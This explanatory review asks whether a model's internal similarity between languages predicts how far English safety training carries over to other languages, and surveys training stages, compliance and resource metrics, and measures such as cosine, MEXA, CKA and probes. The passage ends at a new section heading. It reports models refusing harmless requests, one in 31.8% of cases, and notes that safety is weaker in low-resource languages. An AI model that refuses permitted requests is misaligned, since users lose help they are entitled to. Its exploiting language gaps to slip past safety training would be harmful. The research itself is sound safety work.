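# Does internal language similarity predict whether safety training transfers across languages?

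## What does it mean for safety training to transfer between languages?

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text and, with further training, to answer questions and follow instructions. Most developers train their models on text in many languages at once. They then do *safety training*, which teaches the models to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output, mostly in English. Speakers of Thai or Swahili therefore depend on *cross-lingual transfer*, in which training in one language (the source language) changes how the model behaves in another (the target language).

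Such transfer happens, but unevenly, and models are generally less safe in languages with little text online. How similarly a model represents two languages internally might help predict where transfer will fail. A model turns every sentence into long lists of numbers, and for some pairs of languages, sentences with the same meaning produce nearly the same numbers. A natural guess is that safety training transfers better between such languages.

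### Pretraining and safety training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous body of text. How well it learns a language depends heavily on how much of that language the text contains, and the amounts vary widely. *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a multilingual model for analysing text, reports that one such body of text had 6.11 trillion tokens, of which 4.12 trillion were English, 524 billion Spanish and 0.64 billion Irish, or more than 6,000 English tokens for each Irish one. Developers who try to correct the imbalance only partly succeed. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Swiss model that was pretrained on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data not in English, but the later training that turned it into an assistant covered 149 languages.

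A model that has only been pretrained does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers usually address this first with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which they collect requests with the answers they want and train the model to reproduce those answers. For safety, each pair is often a harmful request and a refusal. Safety examples can be a modest part of the training mix. According to the breakdown in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), they made up about 111,000 of the 939,000 examples for the open model OLMo 2, or 12%.

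In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score any answer. The language model writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If people preferred answers that refused dangerous requests over answers that helped with them, the reward model gives those refusals high scores.

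*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but no reward model. It trains the language model directly to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Many developers combine these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after each stage on SORRY-Bench, a standard set of unsafe requests. The model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests after pretraining and 3.0% after SFT. DPO raised the rate again, and the finished model's rate was 3.9%. The measured effect of safety training therefore depends somewhat on the stage at which the model is tested.

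Almost all of this is easier to do in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes existing safety data as heavily English and explains that it stays that way because recruiting native speakers to write harmful prompts is slow and expensive, and language models often refuse to translate such prompts.

### Refusal, toxicity and over-refusal

Papers often use the word "safety" for quite different outcomes. The most direct is refusal of harmful requests. Researchers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests, have a second model judge the replies, and report the share of requests that the first model answered. This share is called the *compliance rate*, or "attack success rate" in many papers.

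A harmless reply is not always a refusal, though. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of how models that could call software tools replied to harmful requests. When the small model Qwen-2.5-3B replied in Lao without calling a tool, only 22.2% of its replies were refusals. In the rest, it misunderstood the request or avoided the language. That percentage is based on a small number of replies, but the problem is general. If a model barely knows a language, its low compliance rate in that language may be due to incompetence.

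Toxicity tests look for insults, slurs and threats in what a model writes. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists one such test with 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages. Many prompts of this sort are just the beginning of a piece of text and contain no request to refuse, so a model can become much less toxic without learning to refuse anything. Evidence that lower toxicity carries over to Korean is therefore only indirect evidence about refusal in Korean.

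Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often ones that merely sound dangerous. According to *PowerBench* (2026), earlier tests found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones, but the two don't always go together. Neuwinger and colleagues sent current open models harmful requests in 60 languages, along with harmless requests of the same form. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B each complied with 0.4% of the translated harmful requests, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless ones, while Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%. (The over-refusal figures may be too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.) Tests of transfer need to measure over-refusal too, because a model that refuses nearly everything in Thai after English training will have a very low compliance rate on harmful Thai requests.

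### Layers and activations

A model processes text in a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer updates that vector using the tokens around it. These intermediate vectors are the model's *activations*. The smaller Apertus model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the larger one has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192. Counting one vector per token per layer, a 20-token sentence produces 640 vectors in the smaller model.

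That is too many to compare directly, so researchers usually reduce each text to one vector per layer. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses the vector at the last token of the prompt. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) averages the vectors for all the tokens in the model's response. Each text becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the average point of one group of texts from the average of another gives a *direction*, and researchers can measure how far any new text lies along it.

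*Internal similarity* is how alike a model's activations are for sentences with the same meaning in two languages. It should matter for transfer because a model like Apertus processes every language with the same weights. If a Dutch request and its English translation produce similar activations in the middle layers, then training that changes how the upper layers process the English request should also change how they process the Dutch one. But similarity is normally averaged over ordinary sentences. Two languages might have similar activations for weather reports and recipes and still differ in the few features that determine whether the model refuses.

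### Resource level

A rival explanation for uneven transfer is that the model knows some languages better than others. *Resource level* is the amount of text in a language available for training. Most studies that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed attribute poor safety transfer to uneven language coverage in pretraining. Developers rarely publish how much text they used in each language, so researchers use proxies.

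One measure of a language's resources is its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that feeds many pretraining collections. Common Crawl runs a detector that can identify 160 languages on its HTML pages, and publishes the share of pages with each main language. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that in the July 2026 crawl, English was the main language of 40.58% of pages, Turkish of 1.35%, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%. Both Aziz and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues count a language as high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%.

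The proxy is rough. It counts pages rather than tokens, and Common Crawl (2024) says that its data has always leaned towards English. Tagalog, the basis of the national language of the Philippines, has a share of only 0.010%, which *M-GATE* (2026) attributes to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. A model's training data can also differ from the crawl. Yoo and colleagues point out that the Qwen models come from a Chinese company and were probably trained on more Chinese than the crawl share implies.

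The other common proxy is a set of classes from 0 to 5. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) assigned languages to these classes by counting their labelled datasets in two large catalogues and their Wikipedia pages, which stood in for unlabelled text. Class 0 held 2,191 languages with almost no data, 88% of the total. Class 5 held seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese, and *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) still counts seven after a later reclassification. Papers often simplify the scheme, as *MLAIRE* (2026) does, by treating classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, 3 as medium-resource, and 4 and 5 as high-resource.

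The proxies sometimes disagree about which of two languages has more resources. According to the figures in *M-GATE*, Korean has 0.84% of the crawl and Indonesian 1.10%, which makes Korean medium-resource and Indonesian high-resource. The classes rank them in the opposite order, with Korean in class 4 and Indonesian in class 3. A study with a dozen languages could get a different answer about resource level by switching proxies.

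Neither number shows what kind of data a language lacks. Mortazavi and colleagues describe a Persian collection of 72.9 billion tokens, which is plenty of raw text, but also a shortage of the preference data that RLHF and DPO need. Such a language may be a good target for safety training transferred from other languages, but a poor source of it.

### Transfer as a share of headroom

Most safety tests compare languages within one finished model. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) argue in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that this comparison cannot separate the effects of safety training from what the model could already do in each language. Measuring transfer requires comparing two versions of the same model, one with the safety training and one without.

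Yoon and colleagues made such a pair from the pretrained Qwen3-8B. They trained both versions on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, then trained one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary instructions. The two versions are still not perfectly matched, because the ordinary instructions were spread over six languages, so the second version also saw more non-English text.

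There remains the choice of what to do with the before and after rates. Plain subtraction is a poor choice when languages start from different places. A better one uses *headroom*, the distance a rate can still move before it hits its limit. For refusal of harmful requests the limit is 100%, so the share of headroom closed is

$$T = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

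where $r$ is the refusal rate. Transfer is the value of $T$ in the target language after training in the source language. Some invented numbers show how it behaves:

| Language | Refusal before | Refusal after | Change in points | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 95% | 45 | 0.9 |
| Target A | 40% | 70% | 30 | 0.5 |
| Target B | 90% | 98% | 8 | 0.8 |
| Target C | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |

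Targets A and C both finish at 70%, so a test of the finished model alone would rate them equal, even though the training had no effect in C. Subtracting the starting rate from the final rate puts A far ahead of B, but the training removed four out of five of the initial failures in B and only half of them in A. The comparison should also include the source row, because it shows how much effect there was to transfer. A target value of 0.5 equals the full source effect if the source value is also 0.5, but only a little over half of it if the source value is 0.9.

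If every reply either complies or refuses, the fraction of headroom closed is the fraction by which the compliance rate falls. Treating the unsafe rates from Latif and colleagues as compliance rates, we find that the full training of Olmo 3 closed 0.90 of the headroom on SORRY-Bench and 0.72 on AILuminate, where the unsafe rate fell from 35.4% to 9.8%. The result depends on the test even when the model and training are the same, so a comparison between languages has to use the same test for each.

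This measure has three limitations. It is unstable when the starting rate is already near 100%. A rise from 96% to 97% closes a quarter of the headroom, but on a test of 300 prompts that is only three replies. A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 1, so the measure should be reported with the over-refusal rate. Finally, a model that doesn't understand a language may produce few harmful answers in it even before safety training, which distorts the starting point.

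### The question in exact form

To test whether internal similarity predicts transfer, researchers can measure it for many pairs of languages in a model before safety training, then train the model in the source language of each pair and record the share of headroom closed in the target. The first question is whether pairs with higher internal similarity show more transfer. The second is whether internal similarity improves predictions that already account for the languages' resource levels, their *typological distance* (how much they differ in structural features such as word order) and their *genealogical distance* (how far apart they are on the family tree of languages).

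Typological and genealogical distance do not always match. Hindi is distantly related to English but puts the verb at the end of the sentence, while Indonesian is unrelated to English but has the same basic word order. There are several ways to measure each kind of distance, as there are for internal similarity.

A yes to the second question is much harder to establish, because the predictors are correlated. Yoo and colleagues extracted, separately in 31 languages, the direction that distinguishes a model's normal assistant behaviour from role-play. The closer a language's direction was to the English one, the larger the language's share of Common Crawl tended to be (rank correlation 0.774). This result covers only one direction in one model, but it illustrates how internal similarity can be confounded with the amount of available text. If more text both makes a language's internal representations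 more similar to English and makes safety training work in that language, similarity will correlate with transfer but add no predictive information beyond freely available crawl statistics.

If internal similarity does add something, the gain is practical, because safety tests take a lot of work to build. Neuwinger and colleagues needed more than 200,000 prompts to cover 60 languages, and their human checks covered only 11. Measuring internal similarity requires only ordinary translated sentences, each run through the model once, with no harmful prompts and no judge. Developers could use it to choose a few training languages so that many other languages are close to at least one of them. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Bansal and Mishra in which safety training generalised broadly from a subset of languages chosen using clusters in the model's representations. A team that can test only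 ten of 149 languages could also start with those farthest from its source language, where it would expect the training to have failed.

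## How is the distance between two languages measured?

Researchers measure the distance between two languages in two main ways. Linguists compare recorded facts about the languages' grammar, sounds and ancestry, which gives a distance that is the same for every model. Researchers who study models compare a model's activations for sentences with the same meaning in the two languages, so their result is specific to that model and the layer measured. Each approach includes several measures, which can rank the same pairs of languages differently.

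### Typological features and URIEL

Studies of cross-lingual transfer often take their linguistic distances from URIEL, a database of facts about thousands of languages. Littell, Mortensen and colleagues (2017), in *URIEL and lang2vec*, introduced it along with lang2vec, a tool that returns the facts about a language as a vector. Each entry is a number from 0 to 1, where 1 usually means that the language has the feature. There are five main types of vector:

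| Vector | What it records | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Word order and other features of grammar | 103 |
| Phonological | General features of the sound system | 28 |
| Inventory | Which classes of speech sound the language has | 158 |
| Genetic | Which families and branches the language belongs to | One per family or branch |
| Geographic | How far the language's location is from fixed points around the Earth | 299 |

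The syntactic, phonological and inventory vectors describe a language's structure, so distances between them are typological distances. Littell and colleagues print a small piece of the syntactic table for English, Malagasy (the main language of Madagascar) and Kazakh:

| Language | Subject before verb | Subject after verb | Adposition before noun | Adposition after noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
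| Malagasy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kazakh | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(An adposition is a word like "in" or "from", which English puts before the noun and Kazakh after it.)

To turn two such rows into a distance, URIEL uses the angle between them:

$$D(u,v) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the *cosine similarity* of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. English and Malagasy each have two 1s and share one of them, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, the angle between their vectors is 60 degrees and their distance is 0.67. English and Kazakh also share one, so their distance is also 0.67. Malagasy and Kazakh share none, so their distance is 1, the maximum.

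The four columns in the example record only two facts, because a language that normally puts the subject before the verb gets a 0 for putting it after, and the same goes for adpositions. The full database has the same redundancy. In *Modality Matching Matters*, Ng, Khan and colleagues (2025) point out that URIEL treats such correlated features as independent, which inflates the distance between languages that differ on them. To correct this, they group correlated features and replace each group with a single hidden variable.

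### Missing values and the URIEL+ corrections

More seriously, most of URIEL's table is empty. *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (Toossi, Huai and colleagues, 2024) found that 31% of the 4,005 languages with URIEL distances had no typological data at all, 43% had none for syntax, and 73% had none for phonology. URIEL still gave a distance for every pair of languages.

The original paper didn't specify how the distances were calculated, and the two sets of documentation disagreed about whether to use cosine or angular distance. Toossi and colleagues tried different calculations and compared the results with the published distances. The best match reproduced 93% of the syntactic distances. It used angular distance and combined sources with a "union" rule, which counts a feature as present if any source lists it. It also replaced every missing entry with 0 if the language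 had some data and with 1 if it had none.

In the small table, if nobody had recorded where Kazakh puts its adpositions, its row would become 1, 0, 0, 0, and its distance from English would fall from 0.67 to 0.50. The two languages would look more alike because less was known about one of them. A language with no data would have the row 1, 1, 1, 1 and be exactly 0.50 from each of the three languages. Two languages with no data would be at distance 0 from each other, even if they had nothing in common.

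To fix this, Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024) added five databases in *URIEL+*, which raised the number of languages with syntactic data from 2,269 to 3,730 and introduced features of word structure for the first time. URIEL+ gives no distance for a pair of languages without shared data unless the user first estimates the missing values. It also gives each distance a confidence score, which depends on how complete the data are, how well the sources agree and how reliable any estimates are.

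URIEL+ improves on URIEL for Croatian and Serbian, which are so similar that many linguists treat them as one language. URIEL put their syntactic distance at 0.71, well above the 0.46 between English and French. In URIEL+ it is 0.00, though there is too little data to calculate a phonological distance. Khan and colleagues also compared both databases with a distance measure designed by linguists, using 20 pairs of Indigenous languages of Central and South America. The rank correlation with that measure rose from −0.05 for URIEL to 0.19 for URIEL+, which is still weak, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

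Even after the additions, 87% of the values in URIEL+ are missing. To test ways of estimating them, Khan and colleagues hid 20% of the known values and predicted them from the rest. The best method was right 89% of the time, compared with 80% for using each feature's average. The accuracy may be lower for the values that are actually missing, since many of those belong to poorly documented languages with few known features to predict from.

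These gaps could bias a comparison of typological distance and internal similarity as predictors of transfer. Random errors in a predictor usually weaken its correlation with the outcome, and URIEL's errors are probably largest for low-resource languages, where safety training is most likely to fail. Internal similarity might therefore predict transfer better only because linguists have not yet described some of the languages well.

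### Reading distance off a family tree

Genealogical distance depends only on ancestry. A family tree of languages starts with a large family, such as Indo-European, and branches downwards into single languages. To compare two languages, we can trace each one upwards until the lines meet. The higher they meet, the greater the distance. English and German meet at West Germanic, English and Swedish higher up at Germanic, and English and French only at Indo-European. Malagasy is in the Austronesian family, so its line never meets theirs.

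URIEL turns the language family tree into a table with a column for each group, where a language has a 1 if it belongs to the group and a 0 if it doesn't. Littell and colleagues show five of the columns: Indo-European, Germanic, West Germanic, Romance and North Germanic. English and German both have a 1 in the first three and a 0 in the other two, so their angular distance in this small table is 0. Swedish shares Indo-European and Germanic with English and is 0.54 away from it. French shares only Indo-European and is 0.73 away.

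The distances rank in the right order, but their sizes are somewhat arbitrary. Ng and colleagues object that the flat list gives every shared branch the same weight, so a recent common ancestor counts no more than a remote one. The result also depends on how finely linguists have divided each part of the tree, because each extra branch that contains only one of the two languages lowers the cosine. Ng and colleagues instead place the whole tree in a curved (hyperbolic) space, where the room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows down a tree. This method improved the choice of source languages for some tasks and worsened it for others.

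### Script and shared vocabulary

A family tree shows which languages share an ancestor, but not which have influenced each other through contact. English took thousands of words from French, although the two are on different branches of Indo-European. URIEL's geographic vectors are a crude proxy for contact, since neighbouring languages often borrow from each other. But they place each language at a single point, which describes English, French and Spanish poorly because most of their speakers live far from London, Paris and Madrid.

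Khan and colleagues acknowledge that neither URIEL nor URIEL+ records writing systems. Script needs its own variable because languages that are otherwise almost the same can use different scripts. Hindi and Urdu have nearly identical grammar and share most everyday words, but Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script. Tokens are pieces of written text, so the Hindi and Urdu spellings of a shared word normally have no tokens in common.

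Researchers usually measure the vocabulary two languages share in a model as the proportion of tokens that occur in text from both. This proportion depends on script, but languages with the same script can still share few words, as Vietnamese and Finnish do despite both using the Latin alphabet.

Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026, *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*) studied how well worked examples in one language help a model with tasks in another. They compared lang2vec similarities with a measure of internal similarity, and tested separately whether the source language used the Latin script and whether it was well represented in Common Crawl. Separate tests are useful because many of the best-resourced languages use the Latin script, so one could easily mistake an effect of script for an effect of resource level.

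### From sentences to vectors

Measures of similarity inside a model usually start from parallel sentences, which are sentences with reliable translations. A common source is FLORES-200, which has sentences from Wikimedia sites in 204 combinations of language and script, including a public test set of 1,012 sentences. Researchers run the sentences through the model in both languages and take one vector per sentence at each layer. This gives two tables per layer, $X$ for one language and $Y$ for the other. Row $i$ corresponds to the same sentence in both tables.

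The measured distance depends partly on *pooling*, the method used to reduce a sentence to one vector. The simplest method is to average the vectors of all the tokens. But in most current language models, a token's activations can't reflect the tokens after it, so the first few vectors are computed with almost no context, and a plain average gives them as much weight as the rest. *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) compares two alternatives. One uses only the last token, because its activations are the only ones that can reflect the whole sentence. The other is a weighted average in which later tokens count more. In a sentence of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) also tests a finer method, which matches the words of a sentence to those of its translation and compares each pair.

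The choice of layer matters at least as much. Translations typically have the most similar activations in the middle layers, while processing near the input and output is more language-specific. Philippy and colleagues measured similarity at the last layer, where activations are used to produce words in a particular language. Kargaran and colleagues calculated a score at every layer, then took either the average or the maximum. So two studies can report different similarities for the same pair of languages in the same model.

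### Cosine similarity and sentence retrieval

The most direct measure is the average cosine similarity between each sentence and its translation. *LinguaMap* (2026) calculates it at each layer, representing each sentence by the unweighted mean of its token vectors. The measure needs only a small set of parallel sentences, but a high value can be weak evidence that the two languages are represented similarly. All the activations at a layer tend to share a large common component, so they point in roughly the same direction, and even unrelated sentences can have a cosine above 0.5.

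Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, therefore also calculated a *cosine gap*: the average cosine for translations minus the average for all possible pairings of sentences. Here is an invented example with three sentences in each language, where the true translations are on the diagonal:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
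| **Source 1** | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| **Source 2** | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| **Source 3** | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The average cosine of the translations is high, at 0.947, but it is only 0.014 above the average of the whole table, 0.932.

Sentence length causes further trouble. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, showed that averaging over more tokens cancels out more of what is specific to each token and leaves the common component. If two unrelated sentences have $a$ and $b$ tokens, their expected cosine is about

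$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/a}\;\sqrt{1+\rho/b}}$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of the token-to-token variation relative to the common component. In Mitra and Kumar's simulation with random vectors, $\rho$ was about 41. With that value, two unrelated sentences of 20 tokens have an expected cosine of 0.33. If one of them has 60 tokens instead, it rises to 0.44. Models often split text in low-resource languages into many more tokens than the English equivalent, which could make those languages look closer to English than they are.

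Mitra and Kumar also tested real translations in Mistral-7B, an open model. The ratio of the two sentences' lengths accounted for 23% of the variance in cosine between English and French, and 33% between English and German. Some of this effect might reflect real differences in meaning, because a translation of very different length may be a looser one. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with *LinguaMap*, which states that averaged cosine captures shared meaning robustly even when languages split into tokens very differently. Length should affect the cosine gap less, because the unrelated pairings come from the same two languages and have similar lengths on average.

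Retrieval avoids the absolute values altogether. For each source sentence, researchers find the target sentence with the highest cosine and check whether it is the correct translation. In the table above, this works for sources 1 and 3 but not for source 2, whose nearest neighbour is target 3, so the accuracy is two thirds. Kargaran and colleagues use a stricter rule in their MEXA score, where the cosine of a true pair must be the highest in both its row and its column:

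$$\text{MEXA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left(c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{c_{ij}, c_{ji}\}\right)$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between source sentence $i$ and target sentence $j$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Only sentence 1 meets the condition, because the 0.96 makes the other two fail, so the score is one third.

High scores are very unlikely to arise by chance. With 100 random sentences, the probability of even five passing is 0.00016. But the score depends on the number of sentences, because each additional one is another possible wrong answer. Comparisons between languages should therefore use the same set. Retrieval also can't distinguish moderately close languages from very close ones when every sentence is matched to its translation, because both pairs then score 1.

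Some sentences have activations that lie close to so many others that they are often the nearest neighbour, regardless of meaning. *Cross-domain similarity local scaling* (CSLS), a variant of cosine similarity, corrects for this. It doubles the cosine of a pair and subtracts each sentence's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other language.

### Centered kernel alignment

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the pattern of relations among sentences in one language with the pattern among their translations in the other, rather than comparing each sentence's vector directly with its translation's. For example, if a soup recipe is close to a bread recipe and far from a weather report in English, CKA is high when the same is true in Dutch.

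Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it as a way to compare neural networks. First, we subtract the average of each column in $X$ and $Y$, which removes the common component. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is equal to what we would get by listing the dot products between every two sentences within each language, multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. The denominator scales the score so that it lies between 0 and 1.

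CKA stays the same if we rotate all the activations of one language or multiply them all by the same number, but stretching them along one axis generally changes it. Mitra and Kumar are therefore wrong to describe CKA as unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to be sensitive to such stretching. They proved that a measure unaffected by all invertible linear transformations gives the same result for any activations with at least as many dimensions as there are sentences, if the sentences' activations are linearly independent. Such a measure would be useless for comparing languages using 1,012 sentences and 4,096 dimensions.

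CKA can overstate similarity in wide layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the standard formula gives positive scores even for unrelated activations, and that these scores grow with the number of dimensions per sentence. For purely random numbers, the expected CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of sentences. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 sentences, that is 0.80. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but a raw CKA of 0.8 is not necessarily evidence that two languages have similar activations.

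Mitra and Kumar reported a CKA of 0.9997 between English and French in Mistral-7B. They calculated CKA for individual sentence pairs, using only tokens that occur in both sentences, sometimes as few as three. With 4,096 dimensions and ten tokens, random numbers would also score above 0.99. The near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the two languages have the same internal structure, though their evidence that length distorts cosine doesn't depend on the CKA score.

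There are two good ways to deal with this inflation. One is to use a version of the formula that corrects the bias, as Idris and colleagues did. The other is to compute a shuffled baseline by pairing each sentence with a random sentence instead of its translation, recalculating the score many times, and measuring how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* uses a control of this kind. The inflation is less harmful in a study of many language pairs in one model than in a comparison of different models, because every pair has the same number of sentences and dimensions. It can still make the differences between pairs look smaller.

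Picking the highest-scoring layer inflates any similarity measure, because the highest of 32 noisy scores is usually high partly by chance. Gröger and colleagues recommend repeating the layer selection on the shuffled data. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the layer with the highest CKA averaged over all its language pairs. Using the same layer for every pair at least avoids picking the highest-scoring layer separately for each one.

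### Neuron overlap and probes

A neuron, in this context, is a single number that a layer computes. To measure neuron overlap, researchers score how important each neuron is for processing a language, for example by how much the model's output changes when they set that neuron to zero. They keep the top few percent for each language and calculate the *Jaccard index*, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

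$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each language has 1,000 important neurons and 600 are the same, the index is 600/1,400, or 0.43. This should be compared with the index for random selections, which depends on the share of neurons selected. Two random selections of 5% of the neurons would have an index of about 0.03, and two of 50% would have an index of 0.33.

Neuron overlap does not strictly require parallel sentences, but the texts should have similar content. If the English texts are about law and the Thai texts are about cooking, a low overlap may reflect the topics rather than the languages. The layer, the cutoff and the definition of importance all affect the result. Pooling matters only if the importance score averages over tokens. Overlap shows only that two languages rely on the same neurons, which could be important in each language for different reasons.

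A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations. To compare two languages, researchers train a probe on labelled sentences in one language and test it on the other without retraining. Suppose a probe learns to distinguish questions from statements in English and gets 95% right on new English sentences. If it gets 93% right in Indonesian, the model represents that property in nearly the same way in both languages. If it gets 50%, the model might represent the property differently in Indonesian or not represent it at all. Training a second probe on Indonesian shows which is the case, because it will succeed only if the information is there.

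Probes need labels, and each probe covers only one property. Training and testing must use the same layer and pooling, since a probe trained on averaged vectors may fail on last-token vectors even within one language.

### Similar shape and shared coordinates

The activations for two languages can have exactly the same *shape*, meaning the same distances and angles among the sentences, without sharing *coordinates*, meaning that the same information lies along the same directions. Imagine a model with only two numbers per sentence. In language B, the activations are those of language A rotated by 90 degrees:

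| Sentence | Topic | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| 2 | Food | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | Weather | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| 4 | Weather | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

CKA is exactly 1, because rotation leaves every dot product between sentences of the same language unchanged. A probe trained on language A learns to predict food if the first number is positive and weather if it is negative. In language B, this rule gets sentences 2 and 3 right and 1 and 4 wrong, which is no better than guessing. A probe trained on B would be perfect, because B has the same information in its second number.

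The other measures also detect the difference. Each sentence's vector is at right angles to its translation's, so the average cosine is 0. Retrieval fails to find the translation of any of the four sentences. The neuron that varies most is the first in A and the second in B, so if we keep only the most important neuron for each language, the Jaccard index is also 0.

Coordinates matter for transfer because training changes how later layers respond to particular directions. If training in A changes how the model responds when the first number is high, the same change will affect the wrong sentences in B. High CKA alone therefore does not guarantee transfer. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* even calculates CKA between two models trained separately on different languages, where training one model cannot affect the other.

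Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* that something similar can happen in trained models, although a model that learned two languages together would probably not rotate one of them so neatly. They invented pairs of languages with the same high-level structure, which stood for meaning, but different low-level rules and symbols. Then they trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol. To compare shapes, they mainly checked whether sentences that were neighbours in one language were also neighbours in the other. To test for shared coordinates, they trained a probe to detect part of the common high-level structure in one language and tested it on the other.

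Similar shapes emerged from ordinary training. They were clearest in the middle layers, and stronger when the languages had more structure in common or the model had seen more data. They appeared even between two separate models, each trained on one of the languages. Shared coordinates required training on sentences that mixed the two languages. Without such sentences, more data made the shapes more similar, but the probe never transferred well. With some mixing, the probe began to transfer once there was enough data, and the amount needed was roughly inversely proportional to the rate of mixing.

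The paper explains these results by deriving the best possible way to predict the next symbol. The model must infer the meaning from the symbols it has read, then work back from that meaning to a symbol in the right language. Both languages share the middle steps, so the relations among sentences are similar there. But if the texts in the two languages are purely separate, nothing in them forces the model to store the shared meaning along the same directions for both.

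It is unclear how much of this carries over to real models. The invented languages shared no symbols below the common structure, while real languages share names, numerals and loanwords, and web pages often mix languages. Doshi and colleagues checked some of their predictions about shape in Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using English with Romanian and Polish, but they tested shared coordinates only in the invented languages. A low-resource language may well have less mixed text connecting it to English. If so, CKA would tend to overstate how much training the language shares with English, and a probe would be a better guide.

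### General and safety-specific similarity

Researchers can apply most of these measures to any sentences. They measure *general similarity* on ordinary parallel sentences, such as those in FLORES-200. For *safety-specific similarity*, they use harmful and harmless requests in both languages and compare only the features that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

General similarity can be high when safety-specific similarity is low. Suppose a layer has just two independent dimensions, one for topic and one for harmfulness, and topic has nine times the variance. If the topic dimension matches perfectly across two languages and the harmfulness dimensions are unrelated, CKA is still $9^2/(9^2+1^2)$, or about 0.99. The problem is worse with ordinary sentences, because almost none are harmful and so the harmfulness dimension barely varies.

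There are two simple ways to measure safety-specific similarity. One is to subtract the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones in each language, then calculate the cosine between the two differences. In a model that has learned to refuse, this difference is the *refusal direction*. The other is to train a probe to tell harmful from harmless requests in English and test it in the target language.

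Both differ from *harmful-harmless separation*, which is how cleanly harmful and harmless requests fall into separate groups within one language. If food and weather in the toy example were harmful and harmless requests, separation would be perfect in both languages, but the English probe would still fail.

The harmful and harmless requests need to be carefully matched. If the harmful ones are longer or mention weapons more often, a probe may learn to detect length or weapons instead of harm. Matched sets like the one from Neuwinger and colleagues reduce this risk. Similarity also needs to be measured before safety training, because afterwards it may partly result from the transfer it is supposed to predict.

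Safety-specific similarity seems closer to what safety training changes, but it is harder to measure than general similarity because it requires harmful requests in every target language. The model does not have to answer these requests, so there are still no replies to judge.

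## Which distances predict the transfer of ordinary skills?

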